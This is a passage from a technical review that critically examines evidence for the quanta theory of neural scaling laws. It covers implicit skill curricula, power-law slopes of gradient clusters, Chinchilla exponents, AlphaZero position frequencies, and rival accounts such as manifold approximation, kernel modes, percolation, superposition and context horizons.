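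The order in which the candidates appeared is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't clearly show that demand matters. Minniti and colleagues estimated each candidate's complexity from the number of parameter groups that helped build it. With stopping thresholds of 1%, 3% and 5%, the rank correlation between learning time and demand divided by complexity was −0.77, −0.78 and −0.74. For complexity alone, it was 0.68, 0.81 and 0.87, so including demand improved the prediction only at the lowest threshold. All three analyses also used the same training run.

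### An implicit curriculum

Researchers can write tests for skills that people recognise and check when language models pass them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* does this to test its "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models acquire skills in a stable order, with complex skills building on simpler ones.

The study used 53 simple tasks and 38 composites. The simple tasks included copying a string, putting a word in capitals, forming a plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital, arithmetic, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The composites chained simple operations. For example, a model turns "run" into "RUNNING" by finding the "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals, and turns "hola" into "olleh" by translating the word and then reversing the letters. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

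The main comparison covers ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model from the first trillion tokens of training. They said a task had emerged at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded 80%.

Tasks emerged in a similar order across models. The rank correlations for the 45 pairs of models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. Copying and simple pronouns came early, followed by changes of capitalisation, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder and composite tasks.

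The agreement depends heavily on how emergence is defined. When the threshold was half of the model's own best score on the task, the mean correlation fell to 0.53, and the lowest was 0.09. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* argues that relative thresholds are misleading because a weak model can reach one without being able to do the task. A model whose best score is 4%, for example, passes at 2%. This objection is reasonable, but a fixed threshold also has a problem, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place. If two models failed to learn the same 45 of 90 tasks and learned the other 45 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86. Correlations over only the tasks that both models learn would better measure whether they learn them in the same order.

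None of this tests the role of frequency, because the study did not measure how often the training text uses each skill. Chang and colleagues found that models learn common tokens early, but token frequency doesn't measure skill frequency, since a common token can require a rare skill and the same skill can help with many rare tokens. Of the two LLM360 models, Amber trained mainly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet the orders in which they learned the skills had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that either the tested skills have similar relative frequencies in both mixtures, or difficulty or dependency affects the order more than frequency does.

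### Do components come before composites?

In 54 of 76 cases (71%), a composite emerged no earlier than either of its components. It emerged before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three. These results support the hypothesis as a tendency but not as a rule.

Even this tendency could arise without any dependency in learning. Suppose a model can translate a word and capitalise a word with 85% accuracy each, and its errors are independent. It would get both steps right 72% of the time, so both simple tasks would pass the 80% threshold before the composite did, although the model only has to do each step more reliably. The composite would pass once each step reached about 89% accuracy. The same scoring effect makes long answers seem to improve suddenly.

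Composites that a model never learns also count as emerging after their components. This probably includes most composites that involve reversing a word, since their accuracy usually stayed at zero throughout training. These cases are consistent with the hypothesis, but equally consistent with reversal being too hard for these models.

The exceptions may be due as much to the tests as to the models. All three composites that emerged before both components involved finding a first letter. The input for the simple version of this task could be a whole sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the input for the composites was a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", for which the right answer was "a". The composites may therefore have been easier tests of the same skill. A model can also sometimes find the first letter of a translation without translating, because related words in English,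 French and Spanish often begin with the same letter.

The study also tested whether the models' activations reflect the curriculum. For each task, it averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over examples that the model answered correctly. It then predicted each composite task's accuracy curve from the curves of other tasks, using the similarity between these averages. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the predictions were off by about 7 percentage points on average. When the predictions used only simple tasks, the error rose to 21 points, although the predicted curves still had roughly the right shape.

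So composites share something that their components don't fully capture. It could be the ability to combine operations, but many composites are very similar to each other. A good prediction for "translate French to English, then capitalise" may come largely from "translate Spanish to English, then capitalise". Leaving out all tasks with the same second step would show whether the predictions depend on such near-duplicates.

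### The same text after a different start

A stronger test of conditional complexity would keep the frequencies in the text fixed and change only what the model knows before training on it. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) came close to this in *Logic Before Language*. They trained models with 254 million parameters to predict the next step of a proof, using 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. They then discarded the parameters tied to the logical symbols and trained the models on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary English. Other models trained first on bracket languages or simple algorithms such as sorting, or started the English training with random parameters.

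Cheng and colleagues followed the 17 tasks from the implicit curriculum study on which at least one model reached 80% accuracy. The model that started with logic needed 36 billion fewer tokens of English to reach a mean accuracy of 80% than the model that started with random parameters. Its final mean accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for the model that started with bracket languages, 77.3% for the one that started with random parameters and 76.8% for the one that started with algorithms.

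All four models trained on the same English text, so use frequencies can't explain the differences. The amount of earlier training can't explain them either, because the logic training took only 2.5 billion tokens and training on algorithms gave no benefit. Conditional complexity is a natural explanation, since some of what a model learns from proofs, such as keeping track of which symbol stands for what, could make later skills easier to learn. But each kind of start had only one full training run, so differences between seeds could account for some of the gap.

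Averages over tasks also can't show whether the order changed. If logic makes every skill easier to learn by the same factor, all 17 tasks should emerge earlier but in the same order. If it supplies particular prerequisites, the tasks that need them should move up in the order. Comparing the order across the four models, with several seeds for each, would distinguish these possibilities.

### Skills defined by hand

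Hand-written tests avoid several problems with clustering. It is clear what each test measures, and researchers can apply it to any model without choosing a number of clusters or comparing gradients. They can also use the tests to compare networks whose internal directions have nothing in common.

A test that people consider simple may not correspond to a unit in the model, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* explicitly does not claim that it does. All of the study's tasks are given as prompts, so a model that can't follow the format will fail even if it has the skill. A model also doesn't have to solve a composite task by solving each component. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), cited in the study, found that models sometimes compute the intermediate result and sometimes go directly from the input to the answer. A model that has often seen "BONJOUR" where an English text would have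 "HELLO" might not need to translate and capitalise separately.

Scores on these tests may also be only weakly related to the loss that scaling laws describe. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the model that started with logic and the one that started with bracket languages had the same final perplexity on English text (11.074), and so the same average loss, but their mean accuracies on the 17 tasks differed by 7 percentage points. Either these skills contribute very little to the average loss, or the bracket-language model made up for being worse at them with other skills that the tests don't cover.

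The number-naming study allows a comparison between a hand-written breakdown of a task and what a transformer does. Minniti and colleagues wrote a short program for naming numbers, with 20 operations arranged in ten levels, and trained a Q-model to follow it. They then trained a ten-layer transformer with an added objective that rewarded each layer for matching one level of the Q-model. The added objective raised the transformer's accuracy on whole numbers from 84.9% to 94.7%, and on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, from 61.7% to 89.0%.

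The program's division of labour is clearly useful, although Minniti and colleagues did not report control runs with shuffled targets, which would show how much of the gain depends on the division's specific structure. But when the transformer was trained without the additional objective, its layers didn't match the program's levels. It learned to name most of the numbers correctly while apparently dividing the work in some other way.

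## Do use frequencies follow a power law?

The quanta hypothesis requires a long tail of rare skills whose use frequencies follow a power law. Researchers have no list of quanta to count, so they have to rely on substitutes such as cluster sizes.

### Measuring the slope

Michaud and colleagues made the most direct attempt to test this on text, using the clusters that their gradient method found among 10,000 tokens from The Pile. If each cluster contains the tokens that rely on one quantum, its size should be roughly proportional to how often that quantum is used. The cluster sizes, ranked from largest to smallest and plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, should then fall on a straight line with a slope of −1.083, the value that the Pythia scaling exponent implies.

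The algorithm takes the number of clusters as an input, and each number gives a different curve. Some of these curves don't look much like a power law, because they sag in the middle and drop steeply at the end. Michaud and colleagues therefore drew the curves for many numbers of clusters on the same axes and measured the slope of their envelope, the upper edge that the curves form together. For example, if the 50th-largest cluster has 60 tokens when there are 100 clusters, 45 when there are 400 and 20 when there are 1,000, the envelope at rank 50 is 60.

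Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the envelope had a slope of about −1.24, which is 0.16 steeper than predicted. Michaud and colleagues considered this compatible with their theory because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an uncertainty of 0.2 allows slopes from −1.04 to −1.44, which correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. Learning a hundred times as many quanta would remove 17% of the reducible loss if α were 0.04, and 87% if it were 0.44.

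The uncertainty estimate comes from a simulation with 1,000 artificial subtasks, whose sizes followed a power law with a known exponent. Each token's gradient was a random vector made up of a centre for its subtask plus noise. Michaud and colleagues chose a high noise level and 1,000 dimensions because the resulting curves had the same sag and drop as the curves for text. Steeper distributions produced steeper envelopes, but exponents estimated from the envelope were off by about 0.2.

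The error was larger on a trained network. Michaud and colleagues applied the same procedure to 10,000 examples of multitask sparse parity, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, but the envelope's slope was only about −1.1. If the method had the same bias on text, the true slope there would be about −1.5, and α would be about 0.5 instead of 0.083. The bias on text may well be different, but this was their only check on a trained network with a known slope, and the error was almost twice the difference between the measured and predicted slopes on text.

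Part of the problem may be the envelope, because every curve divides up the same 10,000 tokens. If an algorithm ignored the gradients and made groups of equal size, 100 groups would give a curve that is flat at 100 tokens and ends at rank 100, and 500 groups would give one that is flat at 20 tokens and ends at rank 500. The envelope would pass through the ends of these curves, where the size is 10,000 divided by the rank, so its slope would be exactly −1.

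This can happen even if the groups are unequal. If doubling the number of clusters halves all the sizes and stretches the curve over twice as many ranks, the envelope has a slope of −1 whatever the shape of the curve. A slope near −1 is therefore the default result, and the predicted −1.083 is almost the same. In the simulation, the envelope depended on the true frequencies, so the measured −1.24 is probably not meaningless. But the method's error is at least 0.2, which is too large to distinguish the prediction from the default.

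### Which slope to expect

The prediction of −1.083 is also less certain because it takes α to be 0.083. In the theory, α describes how fast the reducible loss falls, but 0.083 is the exponent for the whole mean loss, including the part that no model can remove.

This can make a large difference. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the "Chinchilla" law to a large set of training runs:

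L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, and the part of the loss due to limited model size falls with an exponent of 0.34. For 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a total loss of 3.30 nats at 19 million parameters and 2.20 nats at 2.5 billion, which is about the size range of the six Pythia models. A pure power law between these two points has an exponent of 0.083.

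The two numbers match so closely by luck, since the models had different training text. But the calculation shows that a total-loss exponent of 0.083 is compatible with a much larger α. If α is 0.34, the clusters should have a slope of −1.34, which is also compatible with the measured −1.24.

The clusters and the scaling law also concern different quanta. Michaud and colleagues clustered only tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, so the clusters describe quanta that this model had already learned. The scaling law depends on the quanta that only the larger models had learned. Comparing the two slopes assumes that the same power law covers both common and rarer quanta.

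### A long tail in a small sample

A sample of 10,000 tokens is also small for measuring a long tail. Suppose α is 0.083 and each token relies on one quantum. The kth quantum then has a use frequency of

p_k = k^(−1.083) / 12.63,

and a random sample should contain about 10,000·p_k tokens that rely on it. This number falls below one at about rank 475. But there are so many quanta beyond that rank that together they account for 57% of all tokens.

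In a typical sample, only about 450 quanta would appear more than once, while about 5,500 would appear exactly once. The algorithm has to put every token in a cluster, even one that is the only example of its quantum. These single examples, which make up more than half of the tokens, would distort the cluster sizes.

Even a perfect grouping would give the wrong slope over the ranks that Michaud and colleagues used. The 100th-largest group would contain about six tokens, and every group from about the 450th to the 1,000th would contain one, so a line from rank 100 to rank 1,000 would have a slope of about −0.8.

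How serious this is depends heavily on α:

| | α = 0.083 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank beyond which a quantum should appear less than once in 10,000 tokens | 475 | 376 |
| Share of all tokens that rely on quanta beyond that rank | 57% | 11% |
| Number of quanta needed to cover 90% of all tokens | about 630 billion | about 500 |

Both numbers in the last row are hard to believe. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so 630 billion quanta would be more than two per token. 500 quanta seems far too few to cover most of grammar, vocabulary and common knowledge. If the true exponent is close to 1.083 over the measured range, the frequencies probably fall faster among the rarer quanta.

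These numbers are for ordinary text, but Michaud and colleagues kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats. In the simplest version of the theory, this removes every token whose quantum the model has not learned and leaves the relative frequencies of the other quanta unchanged. If the model had learned exactly the 1,000 most common quanta, a filtered sample of 10,000 tokens should contain about twelve examples of the 100th and one of the 1,000th. If it had learned the 10,000 most common, quanta with an expected count below one would still make up about 18% of the sample. The filter therefore makes the sampling problem much smaller by removing the rarest quanta.

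Filtering can also change the slope. A model can have a skill and still give the right token a probability below 90%, for instance when several words would fit. If tokens that rely on rarer quanta pass the filter less often, the cluster sizes will fall more steeply than the true frequencies. If the pass rate were 30% lower at rank 1,000 than at rank 100, the slope would steepen by about 0.16, enough to account for the whole difference between the predicted and measured slopes. Michaud and colleagues also removed many tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the text, so the sample underrepresents copying, which is probably one of the most frequently used skills.

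### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) warn in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* that a straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law. Other distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, can look almost straight over a limited range. Fitting a line to the points by least squares can also give a badly biased exponent.

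They recommend estimating the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. The next step is to draw artificial samples from the fitted power law and check whether the real data deviate from it more than these samples do. The last step is to test whether a lognormal or another alternative fits just as well.

Michaud and colleagues reported only a slope for the text clusters. The recommended tests would be difficult to apply to the envelope, because it combines many divisions of the same tokens and is not a sample from any single distribution. Their ranks also span only a factor of ten, over which other curves can look like power laws. For example, a curve whose slope steepened steadily from −1 at rank 100 to −1.4 at rank 1,000 would not be a power law, and the theory's α would go from 0 to 0.4. But the curve would never depart by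 more than about 12% from a straight line between its ends. In a cluster of 30 tokens, that is about four tokens, less than the variation expected from chance.

### What learning times add

The learning-time spectrum of Wang and colleagues might seem to offer better evidence, because it covers a million tokens and is also roughly a power law. In the original quanta theory, where the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k, the share of tokens that rely on quanta not yet learned falls as t^(−α/(α+1)) with training time t. The density of learning times is the rate at which this share shrinks:

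density of learning times ∝ t^(−(1 + α/(α+1))).

With α = 0.083, the exponent is about 1.077.

If the learning pulses are narrow and similar, the rate at which the loss falls has the same shape as the spectrum. A power-law loss curve then implies a power-law spectrum and determines its exponent, so the spectrum is not independent evidence about use frequencies.

The loss curve and the spectrum could both match the theory's predictions exactly even if the frequencies did not follow a power law. This would happen if all quanta were equally common but some were much harder to learn than others, and their learning times had the density above.

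Ruling this out requires measuring frequency separately. Wang and colleagues measured it for tokens and found that average learning time falls clearly as a token's frequency in the corpus rises. This supports the idea that frequency matters, but they measured the frequency of tokens, not skills.

### The exponents for data and parameters

The exponent measured on Pythia is too small to test the predicted relation between the data and parameter exponents, α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N), but the Chinchilla exponents are large enough.

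With a parameter exponent α_N of 0.34, the quanta theory predicts a data exponent α_D of 0.25. Hoffmann and colleagues measured 0.28, which Michaud and colleagues noted is slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents. But Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fit them poorly. Their own fit gives almost the same α_N but a much higher α_D.

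| | α_N | α_D predicted from α_N | α_D fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The predicted data exponent, α/(1 + α), is smaller than α for every positive α, but in the refit the data exponent is the larger of the two. Halving the part of the loss due to limited data would take about 14 times as much data with the predicted exponent, but only 6.5 times as much with the fitted one.

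The original theory fails here, but this is weak evidence about whether use frequencies follow a power law. The relation between the exponents also depends on how the number of examples or steps needed to learn a quantum varies with its frequency. In the parity experiments, Michaud and colleagues set the frequencies to an exact power law, and α_D was still well above the prediction when α was small. If the domino effect lasted throughout training on text that a model sees only once, the two exponents would be equal, which is much closer to the refit.

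The Chinchilla exponents could also be misleading if the losses follow the joint quanta formula that Xu and colleagues tested. A better test would be to fit that formula to the same data twice, once with the exponents linked as the theory requires and once with both free, and compare how well the two fits predict held-out runs.

### Counting board positions

Researchers can count how often each position occurs in a board game. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, did this for games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search through possible continuations improves on those suggestions. Neumann and Gros trained networks of different sizes on four games and used board positions as stand-ins for quanta.

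In Connect Four and Pentago, the frequencies of positions followed a power law in their rank, with exponents of about 0.8 to 1.0. Random moves gave a similar pattern, so it doesn't depend on good play. Connect Four has seven possible opening moves. If players always chose at random among seven moves, and no two sequences of moves led to the same position, each of the seven positions after one move would occur in a seventh of the games, and each of the 49 positions after two moves would occur in one game out of 49. Each further move would make the positions seven times as numerous and each one a seventh as common, so on a log-log plot of frequency against rank, the frequencies would fall in steps along a line with a slope of −1. The rules of the real game smooth out these steps.

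Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for language. They assume that text contains simple regularities and more complex ones built from them. If each level has *a* times as many regularities as the one below, and text uses each of them *q* times less often, the rank-frequency slope is about −log *q*/log *a*. For example, ten times as many regularities at each level, each about 12 times rarer, would give a slope of −1.083. This is a good reason to find a power law plausible, because it requires only that the number of regularities grow and their frequency fall by constant factors from level to level. But the argument can't predict the slope without values for *a* and *q*, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

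The exponents for board positions don't fit the quanta theory if each position is a quantum. The theory subtracts one from the frequency exponent to get α_N, so exponents of 0.8 to 1.0 would make α_N negative or zero. Yet the playing strength of agents in Connect Four and Pentago rises as a power of network size. Playing strength is not the same as loss, so this doesn't directly contradict the theory, but the exponent for positions can't simply be put into the formula for language models.

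The theory also predicts that a network with room for n quanta should have a low loss on the n most common ones and a high loss on the rest. Neumann and Gros found instead that the loss in Connect Four rose smoothly with rank. They suggest this is because positions are not independent tasks. Learning to spot a threat in one position helps in thousands of others, including some the network has never seen. But the smooth rise is not strong evidence against discrete learning, because the losses were averaged over many positions.

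The order of learning agrees better with the theory. The networks had the lowest loss on the most common positions, although a conventional solver takes exponentially longer on these because they come early in the game. This helps separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, since common things also tend to be easy in most data. But solver time may be a poor measure of difficulty for a network, which doesn't have to search through all the continuations to estimate who will win.

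To test whether the frequencies affect the scaling law, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained Connect Four agents chose their moves. With little randomness, the agents kept replaying a few popular games, and the frequencies of the remaining positions fell more steeply. The scaling exponent for playing strength changed with the slope of this decline, but the relationship wasn't linear, whereas the theory predicts that it should be. The agents gave the best moves as much probability as before in this range of randomness, so Neumann and Gros conclude that the change in frequencies caused the change in scaling.

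However, with the least randomness, 75% to 90% of positions came from the popular games, which makes it hard to tell how much the tail mattered. The agents had also finished training, so the experiment shows how scaling depends on the positions agents meet in play, but not how it depends on the positions they learned from.

In Checkers and Oware (a game in which players capture seeds), many games end on similar, nearly empty boards, so some late positions are among the most common. In both games, playing strength increased with network size up to a point and then decreased. Larger Oware networks predicted late positions better than smaller ones did, but early positions worse. The largest network improved on early positions at first and then got worse at them.

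This conflicts with the idea that a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one. Neumann and Gros suspect that the cause is specific to self-play, where the results that follow an early position keep changing as the players improve. Language models predict a fixed text, so this might not happen to them. Removing the late positions from training didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the networks don't learn early and late positions as separate groups.

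The tail remains a problem even with exact counts. Most positions that the Oware agents encountered in training occurred only once, and Neumann and Gros had to leave these out of some of their analysis. They found that this tail was crucial for accurately calculating how frequency scales along axes other than rank.

They also mention an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers on positions from human chess games. Sampling all distinct positions equally often gave better results on chess puzzles than sampling them as often as they occur in games. The frequencies in the training data affect what a network learns, but equal sampling may have helped here because it makes unusual positions more common, and puzzles may contain more of those.

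### Counting facts

Facts about named people and places are closer to what language models learn. Michaud and colleagues include retrieving a fact as an example in their definition of a quantum. To estimate how often the training data states that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, one can count the documents that mention both names. These counts are imperfect because a document can mention both names without stating the fact, or state the fact using other names.

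If a model learns a fact once the training text contains τ examples of it, the model should know facts with at least τ examples and fail on the rest. But if τ varies between facts, a test that averages over many of them may not show a threshold. Suppose the thresholds range from 10 to 1,000 examples and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. The model would then know a quarter of the facts with 32 examples, half of those with 100 and three quarters of those with 316. Average accuracy would rise gradually with the number of examples, even though the model either knows each fact or doesn't.

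Inserting invented facts into the training text at chosen frequencies would avoid most of the counting problems. For example, each fact could link a made-up person to a randomly chosen birthplace, so the model couldn't guess the answer from the name. If the threshold is sharp, the model should give the right answer either a high or a low probability, with few values in between.

Such an experiment would test thresholds, but not whether facts in real text follow a power law. Even if they did, facts are only one kind of quantum, and the theory ranks all quanta in a single list. If the frequencies of facts fell with an exponent of 1.1 and those of grammatical skills with an exponent of 2, nearly all the rare quanta would be facts. The scaling exponent would then depend on the frequencies of facts and hardly at all on those of grammatical skills.

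## Can other theories explain the same curves?

Several other theories derive a power law from gradual improvement, and each takes the exponent from a different property of the data or the network. Even an exact list of skills and their frequencies would therefore not show that discrete learning produces the scaling law. The loss curve is evidence for quanta only where the other theories predict a different result.

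### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treated a network as an approximation to a smooth function. Data often vary in far fewer ways than their size suggests. A photograph of a face has millions of pixel values, but if only the position of the head changes, a few angles determine them all. The photographs then lie on a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions, within the space of all possible images.

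Suppose a network with N parameters divides a d-dimensional manifold into about N regions and fits a linear approximation in each. The width of a region is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of that width, and the squared error with its fourth power, so

L − L_∞ ∝ N^(−4/d).

The exponent is small when the manifold's dimension d is large, because halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many regions. D training examples cover the manifold in much the same way, so this theory predicts equal exponents for data and parameters.

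Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on artificial data whose dimension they could vary. The formula is harder to test on text because the exponent is uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, which implies about 48 dimensions. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same six losses with a constant for the irreducible loss. This nearly doubled the exponent, which would nearly halve the implied dimension, and reduced the fit's error almost tenfold.

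Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) studied kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new example from similar training examples. A fixed formula, the kernel, measures how similar two examples are. The function to be learned is a sum of patterns called modes, and kernel regression needs much less data to learn some modes than others. In a map of house prices, one mode might be a gradual rise from north to south, which the method would typically learn before a mode that captures differences between neighbouring streets.

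If the kth mode accounts for a share of the variation proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the error remaining after a learner masters n modes is proportional to n^(−α). This is the same sum as in the quanta theory, so we can't use the average loss to tell the two explanations apart. But a mode usually extends over all inputs, whereas a quantum helps with only some of them.

The modes also improve differently from quanta. Under gradient descent, the error in a mode shrinks exponentially from the first step, without a plateau. A mode takes 22 times as many training steps to reach 90% of its improvement as to reach 10%. In the solvable model of Nam and colleagues, this ratio is about 1.4 if a skill starts at a millionth of its final strength. Measuring the ratio on single tokens would be more informative than looking for steps by eye, although a token that depends on many modes or many quanta would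 have a less regular curve.

Cagnetta and colleagues object that kernels have fixed features, while language models learn new ones during training. Kernel regression is therefore a doubtful model of how a transformer learns language. But it does show that there can be a long tail of things to learn without each one being a skill that a model either has or lacks.

### Clusters or one manifold

*Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to combine discrete subtasks and manifolds in one model of the data. The model uses percolation theory, which describes how clusters form as one adds random links between points. Linked points have related answers, so what a network learns about one point helps with the rest of its cluster but not with other clusters.

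A simple random graph shows why there are two regimes. If a million points have half a link each on average, the largest cluster contains only a few dozen points. With two links each, about 80% of the points belong to a single cluster. Near the transition, at an average of one link each, clusters come in all sizes and follow a power law.

Near that transition, the data consist of many separate subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law, as in the quanta hypothesis. When one cluster dominates, most of the data lie on a single manifold, and the loss falls as the network approximates the function on that manifold more finely. Brill derived a scaling law for each regime and tested the theory by training regression models on simulated data.

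This model makes discreteness a property of the data that researchers could in principle measure. It also allows intermediate cases, in which a network improves gradually within each cluster but the clusters remain independent. Text might be like this, with a language model learning to count characters and to translate French separately, but improving gradually at each. Brill's experiments used artificial data where the links were known, but it is difficult to decide which pieces of real text are linked.

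### Interference between features

A model's features are in superposition when they outnumber the dimensions of its activations and therefore overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which two features share one number. The first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means that the first is present and a negative value means that the second is. This encoding fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each is independently present 5% of the time, this happens in one case out of 400. A model that stored only the first feature would miss the second in one case out of 20.

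Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked how such interference affects scaling in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They trained small networks to compress up to 10,240 features into m dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled how many features a network represented by changing a term that shrinks or enlarges its parameters during training.

With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the m most common features and leaves out the rest. The loss comes from the omitted features. If the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−(α+1)), the loss falls as m^(−α). This is essentially the quanta theory with features in place of skills.

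With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. With 50,000 features, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces this minimum from 0.00098 to 0.00048. Doubling the width therefore roughly halves the loss, and it does so by making many features slightly clearer, not by adding missing ones.

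With strong superposition, the feature frequencies hardly matter. Liu, Liu and Gore tried frequencies that fell as a power law, exponentially and linearly, and the loss followed a power law in all three cases. With weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced one. When frequencies fall very steeply, though, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss under strong superposition, and the exponent rises. The measured exponent was roughly the larger of 1 and 2α, so it stayed near 1 for α up to 0.5.

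They then compared this prediction with four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The models' output layers represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Converting the Chinchilla exponent to one for width gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

These are close to 1, but larger models in these families are also deeper, so width may not be the cause. In one experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on text, varying only the width, from 64 to 2,048 dimensions. The average exponent for the total number of parameters was 0.354. In all but the widest of these networks, most parameters belong to the vocabulary, so the total grows only slightly faster than width, and the exponent for width is only about 0.4. This rough conversion counts against the superposition account,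 though these networks trained on limited text and the theory assumes that training is complete.

Liu, Liu and Gore did not study scaling with data or training steps. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does, using student networks that learn to imitate a known teacher network. Without superposition, the students learned sequentially, and the exponent for training time depended on the statistics of the data. With superposition, the exponent was about 1 regardless of those statistics. Exponents for training on text are much smaller. When a model sees each text only once, steps and data grow together, so exponents for data can be used for this comparison. Those that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained from the Chinchilla runs were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6.

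*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. The survey suggests changing a model's width or the statistics of its features. Those changes would distinguish the superposition account from the quanta theory quite clearly. The quanta theory predicts that making rare skills rarer would raise the exponent, while strong superposition predicts almost no change until α exceeds 0.5.

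The two accounts may also describe different parts of the loss. Liu, Liu and Gore divide the loss into a part due to imperfect representations, which depends on width, and a part due to imperfect processing of those representations, which depends on depth. Learning skills is mainly a matter of processing. Interference could therefore shape the scaling law even if transformers learned each skill abruptly.

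### How far back a model can look

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts the data exponent from two measurements on text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). In a corpus of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use a token n places back only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, which gives a maximum useful distance, or horizon, of

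n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

The other measurement is how much a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the next token. Apart from a constant, this uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for n gives

α_D = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. At that exponent, training on ten times as much text should let a model use context from 3.7 times as far back and reduce the loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025.

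Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of transformers trained on these texts. The theory also predicts how the loss depends on the amount of training data when a model can use only the last n tokens. When rescaled by the measured β and γ, the curves for different n nearly coincided. None of these predictions involved fitting a parameter to the scaling law. The quanta theory has had no comparable success on text, where α is usually obtained from the scaling law that the theory is supposed to explain.

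The test has limits. The horizon in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models, because counting all long contexts is impossible. In their rescaling, they also treated the uncertainty that remains with unlimited context as negligible, so their exponents cannot be compared directly with those from fits that include an irreducible loss.

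This theory needs power laws in the data, but these involve distance rather than the frequency of skills. It makes no predictions about single tokens because it averages over all tokens with the same amount of context. A model might still extend its horizon through many small discrete mechanisms, such as one for pronouns and another for quotation marks.

A result on TinyStories is harder to reconcile with a long tail of rare skills. The loss with up to 12 tokens of context approached its floor faster than the overall loss fell. If most late progress came from rare words and facts that need little context, the short-context losses should have kept falling slowly too. Simple children's stories contain few rare facts, though, so the result may not hold for a more varied corpus.

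### A power law without one in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether the data need to contain a power law. They built a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. Nodes have about 13 neighbours each and appear about equally often, and correlations along the sequence fade exponentially with distance, so neither the node frequencies nor the correlations follow a power law.

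Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node had a power-law loss curve even without a power law in the data. Power-law fits had about 7 times less error than exponential fits for network size, and 24 times less for the amount of data. By contrast, Hutter's lookup table has an exponential curve when all features are equally common.

The difference is probably that a model can estimate a transition probability more or less accurately. A program that counts how often each node follows another has an excess loss proportional to 1/D, because its estimates keep getting more precise. This gives a power law without sudden improvements. However, this counting argument doesn't explain the transformers' exponents, and Barkeshli and colleagues offer only conjectures about those. Power laws might form in the activations during training, or larger networks might make good solutions easier for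 gradient descent to find.

They also trained transformers on data of increasing complexity. In one dataset, each token depended only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from real text. Others consisted of text generated by small transformers.

| Training data | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks on the graph | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Token pairs with the statistics of real text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
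| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

So the structure of the data affects the exponents, even though a power law can arise without any special structure. In every row, the data exponent lies between the parameter exponent α and the value the quanta theory predicts, α/(1+α).

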